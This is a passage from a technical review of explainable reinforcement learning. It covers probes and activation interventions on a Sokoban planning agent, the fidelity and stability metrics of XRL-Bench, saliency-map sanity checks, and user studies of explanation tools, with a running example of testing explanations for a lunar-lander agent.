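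The agent that Bush and colleagues studied has three recurrent layers, which it runs three times before each move. Each layer holds 32 activations for every square of the 8-by-8 board, so they could probe one square at a time. They chose two concepts. For each square, the first is the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the second is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Both include the option "never". The labels describe future behaviour, so they could be assigned only after the episode had ended.

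They trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on another 1,000. A probe that reads a single square has just 160 parameters, which limits its ability to work out a plan itself. These probes predicted both concepts far better than probes that took the board as input. Adding the eight surrounding squares barely improved their predictions, so the network seems to store each part of the plan at the square it concerns.

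Bush and colleagues also held the agent still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra passes through its layers. The probes' predictions became more accurate over those passes. In individual levels, routes grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets at the same time, and the agent sometimes dropped a route that turned out to be blocked.

To test whether the agent acts on these plans, the researchers designed 25 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and 25 with a short and a long route for a box. They rotated and reflected the levels to expand each set to 200. The agent normally takes the short route. The researchers added the "never" vector to squares along that route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. They counted the intervention as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison,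 they repeated the procedure with random vectors of similar size.

| Layer changed | Agent's route: probe vectors | Agent's route: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probe vectors were much more effective, especially in the third layer, but random vectors still sent the agent along the long route in roughly 30% of attempts. The random vectors' success rates had standard deviations of over 30 percentage points. Anyone repeating this on another agent should try several random vectors, since comparing against only one could make the probe look far better or worse than it is.

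Bush and colleagues also examined versions of the agent saved every million steps during early training. The probes could generally read plans well in the same versions that benefited from extra computing time. This supports the view that the plans help the agent solve levels, although two abilities can improve together without one causing the other.

### Readable information with little effect

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) got less clear-cut results than the first group in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. They trained their own DRC agent and tested probes on difficult standard levels. They changed the activations just enough to raise a probe's score to a set value, then measured how often the agent's behaviour changed as intended. The F1 score in the table measures how well a probe predicts its concept, out of 100.

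| Concept | F1 score | Average effect | Best-case effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of boxes | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probe for the next box was slightly more accurate than the one for the agent's direction, but changing either had little effect. This was partly because some interventions required a bad move, such as pushing a box into a corner, and the agent did something else. The best-case column therefore counts a success if the agent accepted any of the three alternative directions without an obvious dead end.

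The 7.1% for the agent's direction is far below the success rates of over 90% that Bush and colleagues achieved, perhaps partly because the two experiments used different agents, levels and interventions. A later paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), suggests another reason. According to that paper, the agent's planned path affects its actions only when it isn't pushing a box, because otherwise the plan for the box determines the move. In Bush and colleagues' levels, the agent walked to a distant part of the board, which is when its own path matters most. An average over many states may therefore hide that a concept is important in some situations and almost irrelevant in others.

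Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels in the agent's hidden layers directly, without probes. Each channel is a grid with one number per square. In 59 of them, called path channels here, a high value marks a square from which the agent or a box will later move in a particular direction. Erasing what these channels carried over from the previous step lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the larger drop was not simply due to the number of channels. Directly changing the path channels for boxes redirected the agent in 86.3% of cases, about the same as the best-case result for the earlier box probe. Changing those for the agent's own path redirected it in 53.2% of cases, up from 20.7% with the earlier probe.

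The researchers also traced how the network builds a plan. Some of its weights mark the first squares of a route next to boxes and targets, and others extend the route one square at a time. Walls produce negative values that spread back along a blocked route and erase its last few steps, so an alternative can develop. Where two routes conflict, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other. To test this account, the researchers multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4, and the agent, trained only on 10-by-10 boards, solved a 40-by-40 level. One level is a small test, but a description of the agent's behaviour alone would not have suggested which weights to change.

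Whether this counts as search is less certain. Bush and colleagues see a strong resemblance to bidirectional search. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the agent scores several complete plans and picks the best, though they had low confidence in this negative result. The mechanism in the 2025 paper fits both findings, because routes compete piece by piece and the network doesn't have to score whole plans. Adrià Garriga-Alonso is an author of all three papers, so they are not fully independent. The 2025 paper leaves 21 channels unexplained, although its main results held for four more networks trained from different random starts.

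Sokoban suits this kind of analysis unusually well. The network's activations line up with the squares of the board, so the researchers knew where to look for each part of the plan. A typical lander network has no such layout, so anyone analyzing it would have to search whole layers for concepts that may not exist in readable form. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in another game and in a different type of network, but they leave open whether ordinary agents learn to plan in ordinary environments.

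### Software for looking inside a policy

The basic tools are general-purpose. PyTorch lets users attach a function, called a hook, to any layer of a network, where it can record or replace the layer's output each time the layer runs. A standard logistic regression can serve as the probe, and Captum can score the hidden units. For the lander, all this takes perhaps a hundred lines of code. The owner must attach the hook to a layer that feeds the policy, not one that feeds only the value function.

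A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a small number of active features. It removes the need to choose concepts in advance, but a person then has to interpret the features. Researchers have used sparse autoencoders mostly on language models. A feature that is easy to interpret still needs an intervention test, for the same reason a probe does.

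None of the explainable reinforcement-learning toolkits covered so far lists probes, activation interventions or sparse autoencoders among its functions. ARLIN comes closest, but it uses the internal quantities it records only to group and plot states. Taufeeque and colleagues released their Sokoban models and analysis tools in 2024. With 1.29 million parameters, the agent is small enough to study on modest hardware, which makes it a good agent for learning the techniques. The tools are for one family of agents in one game, so someone with a lander would have to define new concepts and decide how each intervention should change behaviour.

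## Testing whether an explanation matches the policy

A ranking of the lander's eight inputs can look just as convincing when it is wrong, and nobody has a correct ranking to compare it with. The owner can still test it by changing the inputs. If the falling speed mattered most to the engine burn, changing it should affect the agent's output more than changing the horizontal position. Tests like this measure fidelity, or how closely an explanation matches what drives the policy's output. Stability tests check whether the explanation stays much the same when the input changes slightly.

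### XRL-Bench and TabularSHAP

*XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) is an open-source benchmark from the Chinese games company NetEase that runs both kinds of test on feature scores. In four of its six environments (Lunar Lander, Cart Pole, Flappy Bird and NetEase's online basketball game Dunk City Dynasty), the agent receives a list of numbers. In the other two, Breakout and Pong, it receives images. Each environment comes with a trained agent and a recording. For Lunar Lander, the agent is a DQN and the recording holds 219,392 state-action pairs.

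Users work with three classes. `Environment` loads a policy and its recorded data, `Explainer` computes feature scores using the method the user names, and `Evaluator` evaluates those scores using the metric the user names. Seven methods handle lists of numbers, including SARFA, integrated gradients and the perturbation saliency of Greydanus and colleagues. TabularLIME fits a simple model to the policy's behaviour around one state. DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP use the network's internals to estimate Shapley values.

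The seventh method, TabularSHAP, is Xiong and colleagues' own. It trains an ensemble of decision trees to predict the agent's recorded actions from the recorded states, then scores the features with TreeSHAP, a fast way of calculating Shapley values for trees. TabularSHAP therefore needs only a log of observations and actions, but it explains the trees and not the agent's network.

### Five metrics

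Four of the metrics measure fidelity. AIM and AUM set the *k* most or least important features to zero and check whether the agent still chooses the same action. PGI and PGU add a little random noise to those features and measure how far the output moves. With π(*x*) for the chosen action and *f*(*x*) for the output that the explanation concerns, such as that action's Q-value, they are

$$\begin{aligned}
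\text{AIM:}\quad & \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} \mathbf{1}\bigl[\pi(x_{\text{top }k \to 0}) = \pi(x)\bigr] && \text{lower is better} \\
\text{AUM:}\quad & \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} \mathbf{1}\bigl[\pi(x_{\text{bottom }k \to 0}) = \pi(x)\bigr] && \text{higher is better} \\
\text{PGI:}\quad & \mathbb{E}\,\bigl|f(x) - f(x_{\text{top }k + \text{noise}})\bigr| && \text{higher is better} \\
\text{PGU:}\quad & \mathbb{E}\,\bigl|f(x) - f(x_{\text{bottom }k + \text{noise}})\bigr| && \text{lower is better}
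\end{aligned}$$

Xiong and colleagues define AIM and AUM only in words. They describe AUM in one sentence as a disparity, which would make low values good, but in their tables high values are good, as in the formula here. For lists of numbers, the benchmark calculates each metric for every *k* and reports the area under the resulting curve.

A random ranking would be a useful reference point, but the benchmark's tables don't include one. It would label features "important" or "unimportant" by chance, so on average its AIM would equal its AUM and its PGI would equal its PGU. A method whose AIM is higher than its AUM has therefore done worse than chance.

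The fifth metric, relative input stability (RIS), finds the largest relative change in the scores *e* for a small relative change in the input:

$$\text{RIS} = \max_{x'} \frac{\bigl\lVert (e_x - e_{x'})/e_x \bigr\rVert_p}{\max\bigl(\lVert (x - x')/x \rVert_p,\ \varepsilon\bigr)}$$

A lower RIS is better, but its divisions cause problems for the lander. A rise in a feature's score from 0.01 to 0.02 counts as a 100% change, even though both scores are too small to matter. The two leg-contact flags are zero for most of the descent, so the formula as printed divides by zero. A stable explanation can also be useless, since a method that gave every state the same scores would get a perfect RIS of 0.

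### Rankings that depend on the metric

The table gives the results for Lunar Lander.

| Method | AIM (low) | AUM (high) | PGI (high) | PGU (low) | RIS (low) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularSHAP | **0.116** | **0.693** | 5.258 | 4.895 | 2.646 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.188 | 0.663 | 5.988 | 4.321 | **2.623** |
| GradientSHAP | 0.203 | 0.614 | 5.963 | 4.317 | 3.134 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.203 | 0.618 | 5.930 | 4.375 | 2.800 |
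| TabularLIME | 0.323 | 0.472 | **6.179** | **3.755** | 2.871 |
| SARFA | 0.388 | 0.363 | 4.953 | 5.169 | 6.408 |
| Perturbation saliency | 0.382 | 0.353 | 4.847 | 5.528 | 4.878 |

TabularSHAP ranks first on both masking metrics and fifth on both noise metrics, while TabularLIME ranks fifth on masking and first on noise. The masking and noise results diverge even more in Cart Pole, where TabularSHAP has the best masking scores of all (AIM 0.134, AUM 0.960) but a PGI of 0.452 and a PGU of 0.522, which is worse than chance.

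Xiong and colleagues attribute TabularSHAP's average noise scores to the uncertainty of perturbation. Another likely cause is that the metrics measure different things. AIM and AUM measure whether the action changes, and TabularSHAP's trees learned to predict only actions. PGI and PGU measure how far the output value moves, and a DQN's Q-value can fall far without changing which action is best. AIM and AUM therefore deserve more weight when an owner wants to know why the agent chose the main engine.

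SARFA and perturbation saliency rank lowest on every metric, and both do slightly worse than chance on the lander. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to both methods responding to changes in all the actions, while PGI and PGU measure changes only in the chosen one, but that does not explain the two methods' poor masking scores.

In Flappy Bird, where the agent does nothing roughly ten times as often as it flaps, only TabularSHAP had a lower AIM than AUM. For the other methods, the paper's table shows that hiding the "important" features changed the action less often than hiding the rest, although the text states the reverse.

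DeepSHAP gave the most stable explanations in Lunar Lander, Flappy Bird and *Pong*, TabularSHAP in the basketball game, and integrated gradients in Cart Pole and *Breakout*. Speed matters little in Lunar Lander, where every method took under 0.15 seconds per state. In the basketball game, which has 520 features, TabularSHAP took 0.003 seconds per state, while GradientSHAP and TabularLIME averaged around 10 seconds. Explaining all 18,889 recorded states would take about a minute with TabularSHAP and more than two days with each of the other two.

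Small differences in these tables mean little. Xiong and colleagues tested one agent per environment and give no margins of error, so their results can't show whether TabularSHAP, with an AIM of 0.214 in the basketball game, differs from TabularLIME, with 0.215. They also ranked features both by score and by absolute score, and reported the better result. SARFA and perturbation saliency produce only positive scores, so their two rankings are identical and they couldn't benefit from this choice as other methods could.

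### What the fidelity metrics miss

Setting features to zero can create states the agent never meets. If a test zeroes the height of the tilted, falling lander, the network's input describes a craft at pad level, leaning 17 degrees and falling at 6 units per second, with neither leg touching the ground. Its output for that state is weak evidence of how it handles the real descent. *ReShap* (2026) cautions that such masking may make feature scores unreliable, and instead averages over visited states that share the known features, as Beechey and colleagues do. Zero-masking also has no effect on a feature that is already zero. The leg-contact flags are zero whenever the craft is in mid-air, so a method that ranks them last gets credit on AUM for those states, however sensitive the network is to the flags.

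Perturbation tests have a different bias, towards methods that alter the input in the same way as the test. The clearest evidence comes from *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021). Its test starts with a completely obscured frame, uncovers 84 pixels at a time in the order a saliency map ranks them, and measures how quickly a DQN's output recovers. One tested method, occlusion sensitivity, covers patches of the frame and measures the change in the chosen action's Q-value. The table shows its results in *Ms. Pac-Man*, where higher is better.

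| How the test obscured the frame | Occlusion with black patches | Random map |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 3.08 | 0.53 |
| Random pixels | 0.54 | 0.85 |

The method scored far better than a random map in one test and worse in the other. Switching to grey patches raised its score with random pixels to 2.98 and lowered its score with black to about the level of a random map. Blurring, which is supposed to avoid this dependence, was also sensitive to the kind of test.

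Test results also depend on which output is measured. With black perturbation, SARFA was best in three of the four games at finding pixels that affect the advantage of the chosen action. It did less well for the Q-value, and none of the SARFA maps the researchers examined marked the game score, which indicates how well the agent is doing but gives no reason to choose one action over another. SARFA's poor results in XRL-Bench therefore don't show that it always performs poorly.

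For TabularSHAP, the owner also needs to know how well the trees imitate the policy, which Xiong and colleagues don't report. Overall agreement would not be enough. In Flappy Bird, a model that always predicted "do nothing" would match the agent about 91% of the time but could explain none of its flaps. Agreement can also fall when conditions change. *xSRL* (2024) found that its explanations matched one agent's actions only 42.8% of the time under adversarial attack. *STACHE* (2025) avoids imitation by querying the policy itself to find all the connected states in which its action stays the same. This kind of exact search needs states that a program can list, so the lander's continuous readings would first have to be divided into steps.

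Researchers outside reinforcement learning have the same difficulty choosing a test. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) reports that standard criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) adds that some methods pass a test automatically. For example, integrated gradients always passes a test of whether the scores add up to the change in output.

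Another test measures performance over whole episodes. According to *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers commonly remove the features or states that an explanation marks as critical and measure how much worse the agent does. This captures consequences that don't show up in a single decision. But a lander that never receives its falling speed gets unfamiliar inputs for the entire descent, so part of the drop in performance may come from those inputs rather than the missing information.

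### Testing claims by changing the game

People usually draw conclusions from an explanation that go beyond its scores. Someone may conclude from a bright patch on a saliency map that the agent is aiming at a target or avoiding an enemy. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) looked for such claims in 90 papers and found 46 claims across 11 of the papers. All 46 equated bright areas with what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also explained its behaviour. Only three had further experimental evidence, which in one case was more saliency maps from more games. Some claims could not be tested at all. For example, one paper concluded that an agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy, and it is unclear what experiment could refute that.

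Atrey and colleagues propose a fixed form for claims based on saliency maps: certain objects are bright on the map, so the agent has learned to recognise something, which leads to a particular behaviour. They test these claims by changing the game rather than blurring pixels, which produces images the game could never show. For this they use Toybox, a re-implementation of Atari games that draws a valid screen after a researcher moves objects or changes the score. They test three claims on agents trained for *Breakout* and *Amidar*, using three types of saliency map.

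The first claim was that a *Breakout* agent aims at tunnels, the gaps in the wall through which the ball can reach the top. The tunnel is bright on the map. If the agent has learned to recognise tunnels, a tunnel should stay about as bright when the wall moves sideways. But the tunnel became dimmer when the wall moved left and brighter when it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the pattern. The brightness depended heavily on location, so the map was not evidence that the agent aims at tunnels in general.

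In *Amidar*, where the player must cover a set of paths while avoiding enemies, the displayed score was often as bright as the player, which suggested that the agent uses the score to guide its route. The researchers fixed the score, counted it down from 3,000, reset it to zero at intervals or replaced it with random numbers, and averaged the results over 50 runs. The agent earned less reward in every case, usually because it died early. The size of the drop varied, but the brightness of the score hardly changed. Across the interventions, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in brightness ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, and only one value was statistically significant.

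The third claim, that the *Amidar* agent watches for nearby enemies, was based on those enemies seeming brighter. In 1,000 recorded frames, distance and brightness had little relationship. One of the five enemies showed a clear correlation in the expected direction (−0.275), but this shrank to −0.028 when the researchers moved the enemy themselves.

None of the three claims held as stated. The second was partly correct, because the agent's play does depend on the score, as the map suggested, but the map did not show how. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring an agent's behaviour and forming hypotheses, but can't explain it without other evidence.

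They tested only one agent in each game, and in *Breakout* they measured the map's brightness, not where the agent sent the ball. An agent that always digs its tunnel on the same side may have learned to use only that tunnel, in which case the general claim would be false but a narrower one could be true. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019), a study of robot arms, still supports their caution. A distracting object was bright on one agent's map and almost dark on another's, yet it reduced both agents' performance by more than 70%.

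### Randomising the weights

An easier test can rule out some methods before anyone builds an altered game. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced the weights of image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. An explanation that depends on what the network learned should change. Plain gradients changed, but guided backpropagation, a popular variant that discards negative gradients, produced the same maps even when every weight was random.

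After the team had randomised several layers, the integrated gradients map still showed the outline of a bird, but the signs of its scores had become unrelated to the originals almost immediately. A person judging only by eye would have missed this change. The outline comes from the image itself, because the method multiplies each gradient by the difference between the pixel's value and its baseline.

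Huber, Limmer and André ran the same check on DQN agents for four Atari games, using 1,000 states from each. Most of the methods passed. One exception was the method of Greydanus and colleagues, whose maps changed little when the output layer was randomized, even though that layer affects the choice of action most directly. Replacing blurred patches with black ones did not help, but measuring the change for only the chosen action, instead of for all actions, largely fixed the problem.

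Passing the check is weak evidence that a method's explanations are accurate. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the check on specially designed images containing several objects, and guided backpropagation passed. The check can identify a method that ignores the network, but it doesn't measure which of two passing methods is more accurate.

### Tests on agents from 2026

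The most direct recent test, in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026), evaluates explanations in words. The study trained three agents with different goals in Crafter, an open-world survival game. One looks for diamonds, one hoards items and one avoids attacking monsters. A language model explains their decisions in 41 scenarios, using tools such as SHAP and HIGHLIGHTS. The same model then reads each explanation and writes five predictions, each pairing a change to the state with the action that should follow. The program makes each change and runs the agent to check whether it takes the predicted action.

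Explanations from a basic version of the system scored 0.17 out of 1, although the evaluator rated their fluency at 0.99. Another version adds a step that splits each draft into claims, tests the doubtful ones by editing the state and running the agent, and removes those that fail. This raised the score to 0.46. When the language model was asked to reconsider its draft without running the agent, the score was only 0.18.

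Even with the extra step, more than half of the predictions were wrong. The comparison also somewhat favours the new method, because it checks claims by editing states, which is also how the benchmark grades them. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they did not give the basic version as many extra queries to the agent.

The system also explained ordinary classifiers on three familiar data sets, including one on diabetes. On the diabetes data, a language model with no explanation tools scored 0.74, higher than the full method's 0.70, apparently because it already knew what usually predicts diabetes. The same could happen with the lander. It is easy to guess that a craft falling fast should fire its main engine, so a correct prediction there shows little about the explanation. States where the agent does something surprising are a better test.

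Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, address the lack of known right answers against which to test attribution methods. They rebuilt the Atari console in software so that it matches an established emulator exactly on 64 games and also provides gradients. Since every step of the console's operation is known, researchers can check whether an attribution method correctly traces a pixel back to the joystick. So far they have published only a small qualitative demonstration. Because the known mechanism is the console's rather than an agent's, a method that succeeds on it could still fail on a trained policy.

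### A bug in *Naraka: Bladepoint*

Xiong and colleagues describe a case where feature scores solved a practical problem. NetEase trained bots for its combat game *Naraka: Bladepoint*. Expert players follow a left attack immediately with a skill called ShengLong, but the bots usually attacked twice before using it.

The engineers first applied TabularSHAP to many recorded fights. The main factors in the bot's use of the ShengLong skill looked reasonable: whether the skill was available, the bot's position in a combination of moves, its health, whether another skill was available and whether the opponent was on the ground. They then examined one fight in which the bot attacked at steps 10 and 11 and used ShengLong at step 12. Based on the scores, the bot did not use ShengLong at step 11 mainly because an input marked it as unavailable.

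That input was wrong because the game's programming interface did not register the bot as still on the ground after an attack, so it marked the skill as unavailable. The engineers fixed the bug, and the bots learned the combination.

The repair is better evidence than a plausible chart, because the engineers changed the suspected cause and the behaviour changed with it. It shows that engineers can use feature scores to find a faulty input, but not how often TabularSHAP is right, since Xiong and colleagues don't report how many times it misled engineers. The task was also fairly easy, because an availability flag is an obvious suspect when a bot doesn't use a skill. An engineer who read the raw log for step 11 might have found the fault just as quickly.

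### A test procedure for the lander

The owner could test a claim about the engine burn in an afternoon, given a recording and a simulator that can restore states.

1. **Write down a claim that could turn out false.** For example: "In fast, tilted descents, the falling speed contributes most to the main engine's lead over the right engine." Then choose one matching state from each of about 200 descents, and not several neighbouring frames from the same one.
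2. **Check any surrogate against the policy.** Compare their choices separately for each of the four actions and for states near the ground. If they often disagree in states like the one in question, the surrogate can't explain it.
3. **Randomise the weights.** Recalculate the scores for several random networks and compare them with the originals, keeping the signs. Two unrelated rankings of eight features often have a correlation as high as 0.38 or as low as −0.38, so a single state proves nothing. Leave out the leg-contact flags, which may score zero in mid-air for any network.
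4. **Change the top-ranked feature.** Replace the falling speed with values from similar recorded states and measure the gap between the two engines, since that is what the claim concerns. Do the same with a randomly chosen feature for comparison. Repeat the test with small random noise in place of recorded values.
5. **Test stability.** Change the inputs by about as much as they vary from one frame to the next, and look at absolute changes in the scores. Set aside pairs of states in which the agent chooses different actions, because the explanation ought to change there.
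6. **Fly the altered descent.** Restore some of the states with a gentler fall, run each with several random seeds, and record which engine the agent fires and how the descent ends. Include some states in which the explanation predicts something that common sense would not.

If falling speed passes the test with recorded values but fails it with noise, the altered descents are the better test, because the simulator produces only states that the craft can be in. The owner should treat an explanation that also fails there as no more than a hypothesis.

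## Presenting explanations and testing whether they help people

The lander's owner can misread an accurate feature ranking or find it too confusing to use. Fidelity tests don't detect either problem, so explanations also need to be tested on people. Researchers seldom do this (only 23% of the papers in Saulières's collection include a user study). Those who do often ask people whether they understood an explanation without checking that they did.

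### Interfaces for people who train agents

*DQNViz*, by Wang, Gou and colleagues, presents an interface for following a DQN's training on *Breakout*. The user can move from charts of the whole training run to the mix of actions in one stage, then to replays of single games and to the network's image filters. One stage contains 25,000 steps, so the user finds interesting moments with regular expressions, the search patterns that programmers use on text. DQNViz stores each action as a digit: 0 for staying still, 1 for firing the ball, 2 for moving right and 3 for moving left. The pattern `(20*30*){5,}` finds places where the paddle moves right and then left at least five times in a row, with or without pauses.

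These searches helped the team improve the agent. A DQN takes some random actions during training to explore. Some of these freed the paddle from an endless loop, while others interrupted a deliberate move and cost a life. The team wrote an algorithm that acts at random only when it detects a repeating pattern. Over 25,000 steps, the agent earned 4,899 points with 503 random actions under this algorithm, compared with 3,781 points with 492 random actions at a fixed rate of 2%. The patterns clearly matter, but the result doesn't show whether an expert without DQNViz would have found them. The view of the network's filters is less trustworthy because it uses guided backpropagation, which produced the same maps for trained and random networks in the test by Adebayo and colleagues.

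Saldanha et al. (2019), who present another tool called *ReLVis*, criticise DQNViz for specialising in one environment with few actions. The lander's owner can still use DQNViz's pattern search. Gymnasium numbers the left engine 1 and the right engine 3, so `(10*30*){5,}` finds descents in which the side engines keep correcting each other.

*DRLViz* (Jaunet, Vuillemot and Wolf, 2019) is an interface designed for agents with memory. The agent in the paper plays a version of the game *Doom* in which it sees only what is in front of it and must collect four items in a fixed order. Its memory consists of 128 numbers carried from one step to the next. DRLViz displays these as a heat map with a row for each number and a column for each step, next to the game image, the agent's route and its action probabilities. The user sorts the rows, for example by how much they change, and looks for one that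 switches when something happens in the game.

Three experts explored DRLViz for 35 minutes each. One found a row that changed sign when the green armour came into view and thought it recorded whether the agent had seen that item. After checking other episodes, he concluded that it recorded whether the agent had seen any armour. Jaunet and colleagues treat such findings as hypotheses to test outside the tool. The evaluation is weak, since one of the three experts had built the agent and helped design DRLViz. All three rated the t-SNE plot the most useful view, although such plots are easy to misread.

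DRLViz's ambiguity score also needs careful interpretation. The tool defines the ambiguity of a decision as one minus the variance of the action probabilities, on a scale from 0 (sure) to 1 (unsure). With five actions, that variance cannot exceed 0.16, so a completely certain agent still scores 0.84.

*Visual Analytics for RNN-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a later tool for agents with memory, which lets the user interactively perturb the agent to work out what a memory cell has captured. Neither tool is much use to the owner of a standard lander, which has no memory.

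### Asking why, why not and when

In *Why?*, Mishra, Soni and colleagues (2021) designed PolicyExplainer for people who know little about reinforcement learning. The user clicks on the agent's action to ask why the agent took it, drags from that action to another to ask why the agent didn't take the other one, or clicks on an action's icon to ask when the agent takes that action. The answer appears as a coloured line through the relevant features and their ranges.

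PolicyExplainer answers "why", "why not" and "when" questions about an agent's actions using a decision tree that imitates the agent's policy. For "why", it shows the rule on the current state's path through the tree. For "why not", it finds the most similar state in which the agent takes the other action and shows the rules for both states. For "when", it shows the three rules that cover the most states.

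The tree agrees with the policy at least 99% of the time, but the team deliberately overfitted it and tested it on the same states they used to build it. In their HIV-treatment task, where the patient's readings are continuous, they used the 568 states rated most important. A tree built this way for a lander might match the policy in a few hundred states and differ almost anywhere else.

Ten graduate students compared PolicyExplainer with an older system that answers similar questions in text. They looked at nine explanations in each and told the researcher when they thought they had understood each one. They rated PolicyExplainer far higher for ease of understanding and for trust in the agent, and all ten preferred it. "Why" explanations took an average of 39.7 seconds with PolicyExplainer and 97.8 seconds with text, but the times are hard to compare because students gave up on several text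 explanations. Nobody checked whether the students had understood either kind of explanation. The text system also listed every possible condition, so the study compared short drawings with very long sentences.

The study could have included a better test, because one of its tasks involved a robot that could carry two boxes but had learned to carry only one at a time. All ten students explored this task and described the explanations as helpful, but the study doesn't report how many of them worked out the robot's habit. Three HIV researchers also gave favourable opinions of PolicyExplainer, but those opinions don't show whether they would have caught a bad treatment recommendation.

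### Explanations for people who teach an agent

When a reward is hard to write down, people can teach an agent by comparing pairs of video clips and choosing the better one. A separate network, the reward model, learns to predict rewards that fit their choices. Chouliaras, Connolly and Chatzopoulos (2026), in *Themis*, add explanations to this process. If the reward model's predictions add up to *R*₀ for one clip and *R*₁ for the other, it expects a person to prefer the second with probability

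$$P(1 \succ 0) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_0} + e^{R_1}}$$

With totals of 1 and 3, for instance, the probability is 88%. Training adjusts the predicted rewards until these probabilities match people's choices as closely as possible.

Themis can add feature scores to the clips, using integrated gradients or SHAP from the Captum library. A teacher might then notice that a lander landed well while ignoring its tilt. Themis trains its own agents with the soft actor-critic algorithm, so someone who has already trained a lander with PPO would have to train a new one.

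Chouliaras and colleagues did not test the explanations on people. Their teachers were programs that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. In three Atari games, agents trained this way generally matched or outperformed agents trained on the true reward, apart from some sharp drops in *Ms. Pac-Man*. Explanations lengthened the experiments but, as expected, made no difference to the agents' results, because the programmed teachers did not use them. The website also handled a load test with up to 1,000 scripted users.

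### Letting a language model choose the method

Users of the interfaces above must know which view to open or which question to ask. In TalkToAgent, Kim and colleagues split the work of answering a question among five language-model roles. A coordinator chooses the explanation tool, a coder writes any program it needs, an evaluator checks that program against the request, a debugger suggests repairs, and an explainer describes the resulting chart.

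The coordinator's 96.7% accuracy means about one question in thirty goes to the wrong tool. A newcomer may not notice the error, because a chart of important features can look like a reasonable answer to a question about consequences.

*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) measured errors in the written explanation itself. Its system trains a decision tree to imitate the agent, then gives a language model the path through the tree for the current state. In two comparison conditions, the language model received either recorded states and actions or nothing about the agent's behaviour beyond the action to be explained. The agents searched a simulated building for victims. "Rescue" agents cleared rubble and treated victims as soon as they could, while "search" agents explored every room first. Both followed hand-written rules, so their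 true goals were known. A human expert judged 20 of GPT-4's explanations in each condition. The table shows how often the explanations named the agent's goal correctly.

| Agent and type of goal | With the tree's path | With recorded states and actions | With neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue, short-term | 100% | 75% | 95% |
| Rescue, long-term | 75% | 75% | 25% |
| Search, short-term | 70% | 95% | 90% |
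| Search, long-term | 25% | 5% | 15% |
| Search, ambiguous | 35% | 0% | 0% |

Without a description of how the agent behaves, the language model named short-term goals correctly at least 90% of the time, presumably by defaulting to the goal a sensible agent would have. It was usually wrong when the goal was less obvious. Giving it the tree's path helped in those cases, but not always enough. For search agents with long-term goals, the explanations described the agent's general strategy correctly 90% of the time but its actual goal only 25% of the time. A reader who sees that the strategy is right may well believe the stated goal too. These percentages are rough because each condition had only 20 explanations.

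The lander's owner could be misled in the same way. Suppose SHAP gives the tilt the highest score for an engine burn, but the language model writes that the agent fired because it was falling fast and wanted to avoid a crash. The first reason contradicts the scores, and the second is a claim about the agent's aims, which feature scores can't support. Both sound plausible for a spacecraft, so the owner may never check them against the chart.

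Zhang and colleagues found in their user studies that lay readers are poor at catching such inventions. *Show Me How* (2025), a study of conversational explanations for non-experts, names careful prompting and fine-tuning as the two most effective remedies proposed so far. Both can make a model less likely to invent things, but neither checks individual sentences against the policy, which the system tested on Crafter did by running the agent.

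### Can people tell what an agent is trying to do?

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (October 2025) compared explanations by asking people to identify an agent's goal, a question with a known answer. They trained four DQN agents to play *Ms. Pac-Man*, each for 10 million steps and with a different reward. The first was rewarded for eating dots, the second for eating energy pills and the ghosts that these make edible, and the third for surviving. The fourth lost points for every step it stayed alive, so it learned to die quickly. Participants saw a game situation with an explanation of one agent's decision and chose which of the four goals the agent was pursuing.

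The 100 participants came from Prolific, a website for recruiting people to take part in paid studies. They lived in North America or the UK, spoke English as their first language and had finished secondary school. Each answered four questions for each of four explanation methods and stated their confidence in each answer, which gave 400 answers per method. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

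| Method | What participants saw | Correct | Answers given confidently | Correct when confident | Understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset similarity | Video of the agent playing on from a similar moment in its training | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Temporal reward summary | Text and chart of the rewards expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Action description | Text describing the next action | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
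| SARFA | Saliency map for the next action | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

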